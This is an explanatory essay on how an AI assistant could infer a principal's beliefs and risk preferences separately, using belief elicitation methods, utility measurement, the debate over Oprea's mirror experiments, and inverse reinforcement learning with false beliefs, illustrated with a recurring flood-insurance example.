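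*Belief identification by proxy* shows how large the error can be when inferring the beliefs of the wife whose husband may recover from paralysis. Suppose she is risk-neutral and just willing to pay $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must believe he has a 90% chance of recovery. If it is worth nine times as much to her when he recovers, she must believe his chance is 50%.

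The quadratic rule doesn't solve this, even for someone who is risk-neutral. The odds she reports equal the odds she believes, multiplied by the value of money to her if he recovers and divided by its value if he doesn't. If she believes 10% and money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, her best report is about 18%. Paying her in chances of a prize doesn't help either, since the prize is also worth more to her in one case. The homeowner who needs money more in a flood would likewise report 10% while believing 5%. The difference can be purely financial, as when a principal already has flood insurance that the assistant doesn't know about and so values extra money differently in a flood.

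An unpaid question avoids this distortion, because the person gains nothing by overstating the probability of the event in which they would most like the money. This is an advantage over scoring rules when the event itself matters to the person, as a flood or an illness does. The person may still answer carelessly or let hope influence their answer.

### Identifying beliefs through a proxy

Earlier solutions relied on hypothetical choices, very large stakes or a great many observations. Tsakas proposes asking people to bet on a proxy that is related to the event but doesn't matter to them once they know the event's outcome.

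In his main example, the husband is eligible for a trial of a promising drug. The wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. The analyst asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. She is paid for accuracy.

Her payment for the first answer depends on whether he had the drug or the placebo, and she receives it only if he recovers. If he does, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever he had. That value scales all her possible winnings equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The same is true of her second answer if he stays paralysed. The analyst therefore never has to compare what a dollar is worth to her if he recovers with what it is worth if he stays paralysed.

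Suppose she answers 80% and 40%, and let x be the probability of recovery she has in mind while she doesn't know which treatment he got. Her answers have to average out to the known 50%:

0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.5

This gives x = 0.25, so she puts the chance that he has the placebo and recovers at 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The chance that he has the placebo is 0.5, so she thinks he would recover with probability 0.05/0.5 = 10% if he took the placebo. Because the placebo does nothing, she would also put his chance of recovery at 10% if there were no trial.

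*Belief identification by proxy* sets out four conditions for this to work:

- Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. This fails if, for example, the drug has lasting side effects.
- Some result of the proxy tells her nothing about his recovery. Here it is the placebo, so he mustn't know about the trial, in case the hope of a cure helps him.
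- She accepts the stated 50%.
- She thinks the drug makes a difference. If she didn't, both answers would be 50% and any value of x would fit.

Her choices can test only the last of these, and only if the first holds. The analyst has to defend the others by common sense. Tsakas compares this to econometrics, where researchers often replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about a variable they choose for the purpose. If the trial seems unsuitable, the analyst can look for another proxy, such as a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. Another option is a doctor's prediction of recovery, when the doctor may be an expert or a charlatan. An assistant could adapt the doctor example to floods by using a forecast from a source of doubtful quality, but it would have to arrange a real forecast to avoid deceiving its principal.

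The method still needs accurate answers to its two questions, so the earlier problems return. If the wife has square-root utility and the analyst pays her under the ordinary quadratic rule, she will report about 74% and 42% instead of 80% and 40%, and the analyst will infer a belief of about 13% instead of 10%. The error is fairly small because the drug in the example is powerful. If the drug barely works and she answers 52% and 49%, the inferred belief is 32%, but changing the second answer to 48% would raise the inferred belief to 48%. People who round to the nearest 5% can't answer precisely enough for the method to work in such a case.

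## Measuring utilities when the person's probabilities are wrong

An assistant that can't get a reliable probability from its principal could measure the principal's utilities first. In the flood example, once the assistant knows those utilities, it can infer the believed probability from the $5,000 offer. But people usually reveal their utilities by choosing between gambles, and those choices also depend on probabilities.

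### Gambles with stated odds

One simple approach uses gambles whose odds everyone knows. The assistant could ask the principal what sure amount of wealth would be as good as a coin flip between $50,000 and $100,000. If those two amounts are assigned utilities of 0 and 1, the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, so under expected utility the amount the principal names must also have a utility of 0.5. A risk-neutral principal would name $75,000, one with logarithmic utility about $70,700, and one with ρ of about 2.1 roughly $66,000. The assistant can fill in the rest of the curve by asking about coin flips between the named amount and either end of the range.

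The health interviewers in an earlier section used the standard gamble, which fixes the sure outcome and varies the chance of winning instead. Researchers often arrange questions of either kind in a price list, a table in which the choice changes slightly from row to row. The row where someone switches from one column to the other shows roughly where they are indifferent.

All these methods assume that people weight outcomes by the stated probabilities. A principal might suspect that the coin is loaded, or might accept that it is fair and still give the better result less weight than 50%. A principal who values every dollar equally but gives the better result a weight of about 41% would also name $70,700, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that they have logarithmic utility.

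Holt and Laury's popular 2002 price list is especially prone to this problem because it varies the odds. In every row, option A pays $2 or $1.60 and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the larger prize rises down the list. Under expected utility, a person who switches to B on the sixth row, where that chance is 60%, has a ρ between 0.14 and 0.41. But a person with ρ = 0 would switch on the same row if they treated 50% as 41% and 60% as 51%. In *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2016) conclude that this list probably measures the weighting of probabilities better than it measures utility. They built a second list, which probably measures utility better, by varying the prizes and keeping the odds at 50%. They found that the two lists together predicted choices better.

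### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to measure utility without knowing what probability the person has in mind. Their tradeoff method uses an uncertain event, such as a party winning an election, and two fixed reference amounts, r and a larger R. The person compares two gambles:

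- x₁ if the party wins, and r if it loses
- x₀ if the party wins, and R if it loses

The analyst chooses x₀ and adjusts x₁ until the person is indifferent. If the person believes the party will win with probability p, then

p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)·u(r) = p·u(x₀) + (1 − p)·u(R)

which rearranges to

p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)]

The left side is what the person gains from having x₁ instead of x₀ if the party wins. The right side is what they give up by having r instead of R if it loses. The analyst then repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀ and finds the amount x₂ that restores indifference. The right side is the same as before, so

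p[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − p)[u(R) − u(r)] = p[u(x₁) − u(x₀)]

Dividing by p leaves u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), so for any nonzero p, the step from x₁ to x₂ adds as much utility as the step from x₀ to x₁. Further questions extend the series, and the analyst can draw the utility curve by plotting the answers at equally spaced heights.

Suppose the assistant sets r = $400, R = $600 and x₀ = $1,000, and asks three principals to treat each amount as all the money they would have. All three give $1,500 as their first answer, even though they have different utilities and different beliefs about the election. Their later answers reveal their utilities.

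| Utility | Believed chance that the party wins | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (ρ = 0) | 29% | $1,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Logarithmic (ρ = 1) | 50% | $1,500 | $2,250 | $3,375 |
| ρ of about 2.1 | just under 75% | $1,500 | more than $3,000 | no amount is enough |

Logarithmic utility rises by the same amount each time wealth grows by the same proportion, so if every answer is 1.5 times the last, the utility is logarithmic. If the second principal thought the party had a two-in-three chance of winning, the answers would be about $1,225, $1,500 and $1,837. The amounts would differ, but the ratio between successive answers would still be constant.

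The method works only if the person gives the event the same probability in every question, so news about the election halfway through would spoil the series. The person must also always prefer more money, and some amount must exist that restores indifference. The answers must be about total wealth if the assistant will use them for a decision about total wealth. A principal with logarithmic utility who thought of the sums as additions to $100,000 would answer $1,500, then about $2,002 and $2,507, and would look almost risk-neutral.

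### Completing the flood example

The answers of $1,000, $1,500, $2,250 and $3,375 are much smaller sums than a flood would involve, and applying them to a $50,000 loss assumes that the curve keeps its shape at larger sums. Starting from $30,000, with reference amounts of $12,000 and $18,000, would be safer. The principal in the middle row of the table would then answer $45,000, $67,500 and $101,250, which covers the range from losing half their wealth to losing nothing.

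Now the assistant knows that the utility is logarithmic, so the $5,000 offer for flood insurance implies the belief of about 7.4% calculated at the start. Replacing it with 5% gives a corrected maximum price z, where

ln(100,000 − z) = 0.05·ln(50,000) + 0.95·ln(100,000)

and z is about $3,406. An assistant following belief correction would decline the policy at $4,000. When it had only the $5,000 offer, it couldn't tell this principal from the one with ρ of about 2.1, for whom it should buy.

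The calculation assumes that money is worth the same to the principal whether or not the house floods. It also treats 7.4% as a belief, which is harder to justify for anyone who weights probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe show that their method still finds the right utilities for such people, provided that both reference amounts lie below the whole series or both lie above it. The event then has the same weight in every question, so the weight cancels just as p did. But the flood equation now gives the weight that the principal puts on a flood, which may differ from the probability they believe. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 5% but gives it a weight of 7.4% would answer every question the same way as someone who believes it is 7.4% and does not weight probabilities.

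The assistant could tell the two apart by asking what the principal would pay to insure against a $50,000 loss with a stated 5% chance. An answer of about $3,406 would suggest that the principal weights a known 5% at 5%, so the 7.4% is a mistaken belief about the river. An answer of $5,000 would suggest that the belief is accurate and the caution comes from how the principal weights probabilities. This comparison assumes that the principal accepts the stated 5% and treats known and vague odds alike, which not everyone does.

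Qiu and Steiger (2009), in *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes*, measured utility and probability weighting in 124 students at the University of Jena. They used the tradeoff method to measure utility, then used stated odds to find how much weight each student gave to a probability. About three-quarters of the students gave the better result of a gamble less weight than its probability. This weighting had no correlation with the curvature of their utility, so an assistant can't infer one from the other.

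### Errors, effort and transfer

Wakker and Deneffe compared the tradeoff method with the older methods in two experiments with hypothetical outcomes. In one, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. How long they would live depended on the operation and the disease. In the other, 42 students and finance researchers chose between investments whose returns depended on an election.

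With the tradeoff method, the halfway point on the utility scale was 46% of the way along the range for years of life and 48% for money, which was not a significant difference. When people instead named a sure outcome as good as a 50–50 gamble, the halfway points were 39% and 46%, a significant difference. The standard gamble produced the largest distortion. Under expected utility, people should have needed a 50% chance of the best outcome to give up the halfway one, but on average they required 70% for years of life and 56% for money.

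These results suggest that people valued extra years and extra money in much the same way, and that their greater caution about years came from how they responded to risk. An assistant using only the standard gamble would have attributed that caution to their utilities. But the tradeoff questions always came first, so fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison.

Every question in this method involves two gambles, and Wakker and Deneffe report that people find it harder to understand at first than a question about a coin flip. They dropped 13 of the 54 people in the life experiment. Nine had given inconsistent or incomplete answers or couldn't answer at all, and no number of years was large enough to make the other four indifferent between the gambles in the last question. Across both experiments, 16 of the 81 people made every step the same size, which may have been their true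 preference or an easy way to finish.

Qiu and Steiger replaced open questions with series of choices that narrowed the range for each answer. Their students made 54 choices to give six points on the utility curve, and about 42 more for the probability weights. When the experimenters repeated a choice from late in a series, students reversed it 30% of the time. These reversals are less worrying because the options were nearly equal in value by then, but they still limit the curve's precision.

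Errors also accumulate because each answer becomes part of the next question. If each answer adds an independent error of the same size, Wakker and Deneffe expect the total error in the ninth answer to be about three times that in the first. After $1,500, a principal with square-root utility would give about $2,100 as the next answer, only $150 less than a principal with logarithmic utility. But the same $5,000 offer would then imply a belief of about 8.6%, and the corrected maximum would fall from $3,406 to about $2,907. The assistant would reject the $4,000 policy in both cases, but a $150 error could change its decision on a policy priced at $3,100. Wakker and Deneffe recommend checking a series by repeating it with different reference amounts and asking the person to resolve any conflict.

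Paying people for their choices also gives anyone who works out how the questions are connected a reason to exaggerate an early answer, because doing so makes the prizes in later gambles larger. A principal has no such reason if the questions are hypothetical and the answers will guide decisions made on their behalf, though they may answer less carefully.

Even an accurate curve may not apply to a different decision. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues found that tasks meant to measure willingness to take risks correlated only weakly with one another and with people's own reports. The size of the stakes may also matter. Qiu and Steiger used a method very similar to an earlier experiment's but found a different pattern of probability weights, and the main difference they could identify was that the earlier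 prizes were far larger. An assistant buying flood insurance for someone should therefore ask about losses of tens of thousands of dollars rather than rely on how that person bets a few euros or chooses between operations.

### Apparent risk attitudes without any risk

When people know the odds, economists usually attribute their remaining caution to utility or to the weighting of probabilities. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 that each held $25 and 10 that were empty. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box at random. In the other version, which he calls a mirror, they received the average value of all the boxes. In this example that is $22.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake.

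His main experiment had 184 participants, who valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. With the lotteries, they showed the usual pattern of overvaluing small chances of a gain, undervaluing large ones, and giving up more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely loss, much like paying $5,000 for flood insurance when the expected loss is $2,500. With the mirrors, this pattern was about 97% as strong and loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who deviated more with lotteries also tended to deviate more with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62).

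Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated object is worth. People use rough shortcuts, and he thinks policy shouldn't treat the results as preferences. Making the calculations easier had little effect. Changing how people stated their values had roughly four times the effect of removing the risk. In a sample of students with stakes five times as high, the usual pattern was still 82% as strong with riskless mirrors as with lotteries, but loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

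Critics reply that many participants didn't understand the task. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) report in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* that 75% made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of participants gave incoherent values, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. The figure in earlier experiments was about 3%. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a figure of 55% from its own test of the mirror task.

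Confusion alone can produce the usual pattern. A 10% share of $25 is worth $2.50, so a person who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue it about nine times in ten. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% share. If they are equally careless with lotteries and mirrors, their errors on the two will also be correlated. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) summarises a revised version of the critique that attributes the correlation to such noise.

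Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as people progressed. He also objects to the critics' use of medians. Among people who made no errors, the average value of the mirrors still deviated from the correct value in the usual direction, and the correlation with lotteries remained. About 75% of all deviations went in that direction.

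Both sides' figures for the error-free group can be right, since a minority with large errors will move the average but not the median. The critics' medians are therefore good evidence that most people who understood the mirrors valued them correctly. Oprea's 75% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random answers on a scale like this would mostly go in the same direction. Simple choices between two options avoid that problem, since random answers only pull the results towards an even split, but the evidence from them conflicts. Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which people chose almost identically between lotteries and between mirrors, whereas Simonsohn describes one by Wu that found large differences.

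Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. He argues that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational or unique to risk, and that they derived it from general features of perception. He and Oprea agree that the deviations are mistakes. Wakker, who helped devise the correction based on prospect theory, sees this as a reason to correct for them when inferring utilities from people's choices. Thoma would object that the experiment can't show that all such caution is a mistake. The choices of the error-free participants support her, since most of them were cautious about likely gains only when there was a real risk of getting nothing.

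### What choices with known odds reveal

Telling a principal the odds rules out one explanation of their caution, ignorance of the odds, if they believe what they hear. Their choice can still reflect how much they value money, how they weight probabilities, and how hard they find the options to evaluate. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* adds the last of these to expected utility by subtracting a cost:

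V = E[u] − λC

Here E[u] is the option's expected utility, C measures its complexity, and λ is how much the person dislikes complexity. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) also allows λ to be negative for someone who enjoys complexity.

A principal with a high λ might choose full flood cover over a cheaper policy with a deductible because the full cover is easier to understand. An assistant that compares the policies itself removes most of that difficulty, so it would have less reason to pay extra for simplicity. The principal may still want a policy they can follow during a flood. The burden of complexity is also hard to measure. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) finds that different ways of specifying complexity can give different predictions about insurance with deductibles.

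An assistant could adapt Oprea's mirrors to check whether its principal is miscalculating. Suppose the principal would pay $5,000 to insure against a $50,000 loss with a stated 5% chance. The assistant describes 100 envelopes, five of which contain a bill for $50,000, and explains that the principal owes the average of all 100, which is $2,500 for certain. If the principal would pay $4,000 to clear this debt, they have miscalculated, and their insurance offer may contain the same error. The assistant should show them the calculation and ask about the insurance again. If they value the debt at $2,500 and still offer $5,000 for the insurance, the extra $2,500 is much more likely to reflect how they feel about the risk.

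## Inferring beliefs and values together from behaviour

Coin flips, tradeoff questions and envelopes all require the principal to sit down and answer questions. An AI system that manages somebody's money or calendar will mostly see ordinary decisions, in which nobody has stated the odds. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from such behaviour. Its standard methods assume that people know how the world works and choose well apart from some random error, so a false belief can look like an unusual preference. An AI system can instead treat the person's beliefs and utilities as two unknowns and estimate them together.

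### Bayes' rule with two unknowns

Let b stand for a person's beliefs, u for their utilities and a for the actions the assistant has seen. Bayes' rule gives

P(b, u | a) ∝ P(a | b, u) × P(b, u)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the assistant found a combination of beliefs and utilities before it saw the person's actions. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable those actions are for someone with that combination. The assistant multiplies the two for every combination and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior, the plausibility of each combination after the observation.

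The likelihood requires a model of how people choose. In a common model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α·EU), where EU is the option's expected utility given the person's own beliefs. If α is zero, the person chooses at random. The larger α is, the more reliably they choose the option with the highest EU.

Suppose Nadia can walk straight to a vegetarian café for lunch or take a longer way past a noodle shop, which closed for good last week. She takes the longer way, finds the door locked and goes on to the café. Beforehand, the assistant thought there was a 50% chance she liked noodles best, a 45% chance she liked the café best and a 5% chance she simply enjoyed the longer walk. It also thought there was a 20% chance she hadn't heard about the closure, whatever her tastes. People with a reason to take the longer way do so 90% of the time, and people without one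 do so 10% of the time.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the detour | Posterior (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes noodles best, thinks the shop is open | 10% | 90% | 41% |
| Likes noodles best, knows it has closed | 40% | 10% | 18% |
| Likes the café best | 45% | 10% | 20% |
| Enjoys the longer walk | 5% | 90% | 20% |

The most plausible explanation is now that Nadia has a false belief. If the assistant had assumed that she knew about the closure, it would have lowered its estimate of the chance that she likes noodles best from 50% to 36%, and raised its estimate of the chance that she has an odd taste for long walks from 5% to 32%.

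Her next lunch should be more informative, because she has now seen the locked door. If she takes the longer way again, the probability that she enjoys the walk rises to about 70%, and if she goes straight to the café, it falls to about 3%.

Under Bayes' rule, a single $5,000 offer for flood insurance leaves the posterior the same as the prior, because all three principals in the original flood example would make that offer.

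### Comparing a model with human judges

The closed noodle shop example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which presents an early model of this kind. An imaginary walker moves around a small grid of streets with a noodle shop, a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. The model estimates the walker's beliefs and utilities along with several other traits, such as how easily they give in to temptation. A long walk to the café might therefore also mean that the walker wanted to avoid passing the donuts.

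How much the assistant can learn about a walker's tastes from their route depends on what the walker believed. If they were confident that the noodle shop was open, the detour suggests that they value noodles highly. If they knew it was closed, their liking for noodles did not affect the route, so the assistant learns nothing about that liking.

To test the model, the researchers asked people to explain a walk in their own words, without telling them what the walker liked or knew. Forty people explained the walk past the closed noodle shop. Another 31 explained a walk that ended at the farther donut store, perhaps because the walker didn't know the nearer one was open. The researchers sorted the explanations into types. For both walks, the model and the human judges agreed on the three most plausible types, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

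This shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but people may be wrong in the same ways. The walker was imaginary, so neither set of inferences could be checked against real beliefs. Evans and colleagues want alternatives to human judgement as a standard. Sorting explanations into a few broad types also couldn't show whether the model would distinguish a belief of 5% from one of 10%.

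### Learning how a person thinks the world works

Some mistaken beliefs are about what an action will do. To infer these beliefs, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first observe a person on tasks with known goals. If the person seems to act badly, they look for beliefs about how the world works that would make those actions sensible. They then use these beliefs to infer the person's goals on other tasks.

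Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated people moving around a grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard inference, which assumed that these people understood the controls, failed to recover their goals. It recovered the goals accurately when it used the beliefs learnt in the first stage. Estimating beliefs and goals at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They report that learning the right beliefs is usually too difficult when the goals are unknown, so Bayes' rule alone may not be enough to separate the two.

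A single known goal isn't enough either. If somebody always heads for the same target, an observer can explain anything they do by assuming they believe every button leads there. With several targets, that explanation fails, because the person's belief about what a button does must stay the same whichever target they are aiming for.

The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game about firing thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method's best explanation for their play was that they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. A software assistant then calculated where each button press would have taken the craft in the slower game and chose the real action that came closest. Players crashed much less often with this help. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions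 were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The estimated belief was clearly useful, but the players may not have held it. People with slow reactions might play as though the game were slow even if they know its speed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could benefit any player, whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Oprea's mirrors raised the same doubt about lotteries, where an apparent attitude to risk may be difficulty with the calculation.

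An assistant that wants to learn how likely its principal thinks a flood is could look at decisions whose goal it already knows. Suppose the principal wants only to minimise their average drive to work. The river road takes 20 minutes when dry and 60 when flooded, and the ring road always takes 25. The averages are equal when the river road has a 12.5% chance of being flooded, so a principal who takes the ring road thinks the chance is higher than that. The assistant can infer this without knowing how the principal feels about losing a house. But if the principal also dreads being late, they might take the ring road at a much lower probability, and the assistant would overestimate how likely they think a flood is.

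### Choices between unfinished episodes

Developers often teach AI systems what people want by showing someone two short clips of a system's behaviour and asking which is better. If a clip, which researchers call a partial trajectory, stops before the outcome is known, the viewer's choice depends partly on what they expect to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) work out when an assistant can recover the viewer's goals even though those expectations are wrong.

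In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure quickly, and each step costs 1 unit. In clip A it takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B it takes two steps towards the treasure. Counting only the steps shown, A is better, at −1 against −2. A viewer who thinks the left edge is a dead end will still prefer B. Another viewer who wants the same thing may prefer A, because they think a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure.

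Marklund and Van Roy suppose that the viewer gives each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + V(s_T)

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and V(s_T) is how well the viewer expects things to go from the point where the clip ends. The false belief about the edge affects V and leaves r alone. If two clips end in the same place, V is the same for both and cancels, so the choice depends only on the steps the viewer saw. The assistant can learn r from such pairs, then learn V from pairs that end in different places.

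They prove that the assistant can recover the viewer's goals under two conditions:

- The viewer ranks complete futures, including uncertain ones, by their expected total reward.
- The viewer prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must imagine every future using the same picture of how the world works and how the robot will act, and in that picture the end of the clip can't affect what happens in the very long run.

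Some r and V will then reproduce all of the viewer's choices. Any such r ranks complete futures as the viewer would, however wrong their beliefs about the world are. In the proof, those beliefs affect r only by subtracting the same constant from the reward for every step, which doesn't change the ranking.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated viewers who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, although one mistakenly believed the robot could pass through walls. The assistant recovered the shared goal from either viewer's choices between clips. When the clips ended in different places, it needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when all the clips ended in the same place. Few real people would make thousands of such choices.

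The result also depends on viewers scoring clips in this way. They might instead use their own beliefs to judge how each step compares with the best one available. If those beliefs are false, none of the three models that Marklund and Van Roy compare will recover the viewer's goals. In the treasure example, a viewer who thinks the robot can leave on the left would consider moving left an excellent step. The assistant would learn that moving left is valuable in itself and keep driving the robot into the wall.

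Pure risk attitudes cause a further difficulty. Someone who follows Buchak's theory gives extra weight to the worse results, so they don't rank uncertain futures by expected total reward and the first condition fails. For example, an assistant could ask its principal to compare two complete histories, one with ten years of $4,000 flood insurance premiums and one with no premiums and a $50,000 flood loss in the sixth year. Each history specifies whether a flood happens, which leaves nothing uncertain, so neither the principal's beliefs about the river nor a dislike of risk can affect the answer. The answer shows how much they mind the loss compared with the premiums, but the assistant would still have to find out how they feel about the risk.

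### Opposite goals that fit the same behaviour

Without assumptions about how people choose, their behaviour is no evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes any biases and false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A person who insures their house every year may want protection and choose sensibly, or may want to be ruined and choose as badly as possible. More observations can't separate these explanations, because both predict the same choice in every situation.

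Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost no complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act as they do. Their argument assumes a reasonable measure of simplicity, and there is no agreed standard for that. They conclude that an assistant needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from observation. The table about Nadia relied on one such assumption, because it left out the possibility that she hates noodles and always walks towards what she hates.

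Most people would make that assumption. State-dependent utility is a more ordinary version of the problem, because it can be reasonable both to believe that the chance of a flood is high and to place a high value on having money in a flood.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

An assistant will get some of its assumptions wrong, but the damage may be modest. Suppose a principal would pay at most $5,000 for flood insurance and believes the chance of a flood is 6%, but the assistant thinks they believe the correct figure, 5%. It will infer a ρ of about 2.1 when the true figure is about 1.6, and conclude that the policy is worth up to $5,000 to the principal. At the correct odds, it is worth about $4,200. The assistant will therefore buy this policy wrongly only if the price is between about $4,200 and $5,000.

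Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a slight error about a person's beliefs can make the inferred values badly wrong. They measure the distance between true and inferred values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of behaving identically. The assistant has to assume how likely each outcome of an action is. If these probabilities differ at all from the ones the person acts on, then for a very wide range of models the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

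This happens because some tastes have no effect on behaviour at one probability and a large effect at another. For example, an action might give a principal 95 units of satisfaction if a flood follows and take away 5 units if it doesn't. At a probability of 5%, the expected gain and loss cancel, since 0.05 × 95 = 0.95 × 5. An assistant that thinks the principal believes 5% therefore can't tell from their behaviour whether they have this strange taste. At 6%, the action has an expected value of 1 unit. If all the amounts were a million times larger, they would still cancel at 5%, but the action would be worth a million units at 6%. An assistant that is slightly wrong about the principal's belief could therefore attribute a very strong taste to them, or miss one that they have.

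The error in the insurance example stayed small because the assistant considered only utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, which cannot represent such tastes. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible values in a similar way might avoid their negative results. However, the restricted set must still include the person's real values, which is hard to ensure.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct a worst case, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and the inferred values are still badly wrong. But to produce it, they have to alter the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the assistant has observed, which they think is unlikely in practice. They show that, under an extra condition, the average squared error in the inferred values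 is at most proportional to the gap between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour. The condition is roughly that, as an outcome becomes more valuable to someone, an option that has started to lose its appeal never regains it. They acknowledge that this condition fails in some simple problems.

For false beliefs, they show that the gap in behaviour is at most

2|A|R/(1 − γ)² × Δ

Here |A| is the number of available actions, R is the largest possible reward and γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. Δ measures how far the person's probabilities are from those the assistant assumes. If the person believes the chance of a flood is 10% and the assistant assumes 5%, Δ is 0.05 for the flood plus 0.05 for no flood, or 0.1. With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 80. On the same scale, a model that guesses at random among four actions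 is about 1.4 away from a completely predictable person, so a limit of 80 is very little reassurance.

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are better evidence. They simulated people with false beliefs in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, and modelled human play from the games of 10 real people. In general, the closer the assistant's model was to the person's behaviour, the more accurate the inferred values were, and small errors in the model did not lead to very inaccurate inferences. But each test had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad, which left little room for unusual preferences. Skalse and Abate also object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting set of values, although most real problems have several. Their own theorem depends on the rival explanations that this assumption rules out, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

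### Data that break the tie

Observing more choices of the same kind helps only if the competing explanations predict different choices. The assistant learnt a lot from Nadia's second walk because by then she knew the shop had closed. Choices with a known goal, gambles with stated odds and clips that end in the same place are similarly useful because each removes or fixes one of the unknowns.

It also helps to ask the principal for a probability, which the assistant can treat as another observation in Bayes' rule. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the three original flood principals are equally likely, and the principal says the chance of a flood is 10%. People often round, so suppose someone who believes 10% gives this answer 60% of the time, someone who believes 7.4% gives it 30% of the time, and someone who believes 5% gives it 10% of the time. Those figures are then also the posterior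 probabilities of the three principals. Only the principal who believes 5% should buy the $4,000 policy at the correct odds, so the chance that the policy is worth buying has fallen from one in three to one in ten.

Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining observed behaviour with other sources of data. An assistant that tries to learn a person's biases from behaviour alone is less likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who tried this across many similar tasks and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge.

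*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares two sources that an assistant is likely to have, a person's past choices and their written instructions. In an online experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. They later made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. With only two well-selected past choices, it predicted as accurately as it did from the instructions.

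A standard expected-utility model fitted to the same 13 choices predicted 75%, so the language model had no advantage over a simple formula. The instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to describe. When the AI wrote a description from someone's past choices, it predicted about as well from that description as from the choices. People were also poor judges of which source worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% chose the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance.

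Both sources conveyed attitudes to risk, because participants were given the odds and even shown each lottery's average payment. The study therefore doesn't test whether an AI can separate mistaken beliefs from values. To test that, people would need to bet on real events and estimate the chances themselves. The test would also need a measure of success other than predicting choices, because an AI that reproduced a person's mistakes would predict their choices better than one that corrected them.

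Ellis and Huang gave AI models both a person's past choices and their written instructions, in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. If a principal's choices conflict with what they say about risk, what their assistant does may therefore depend on which company's model it uses.

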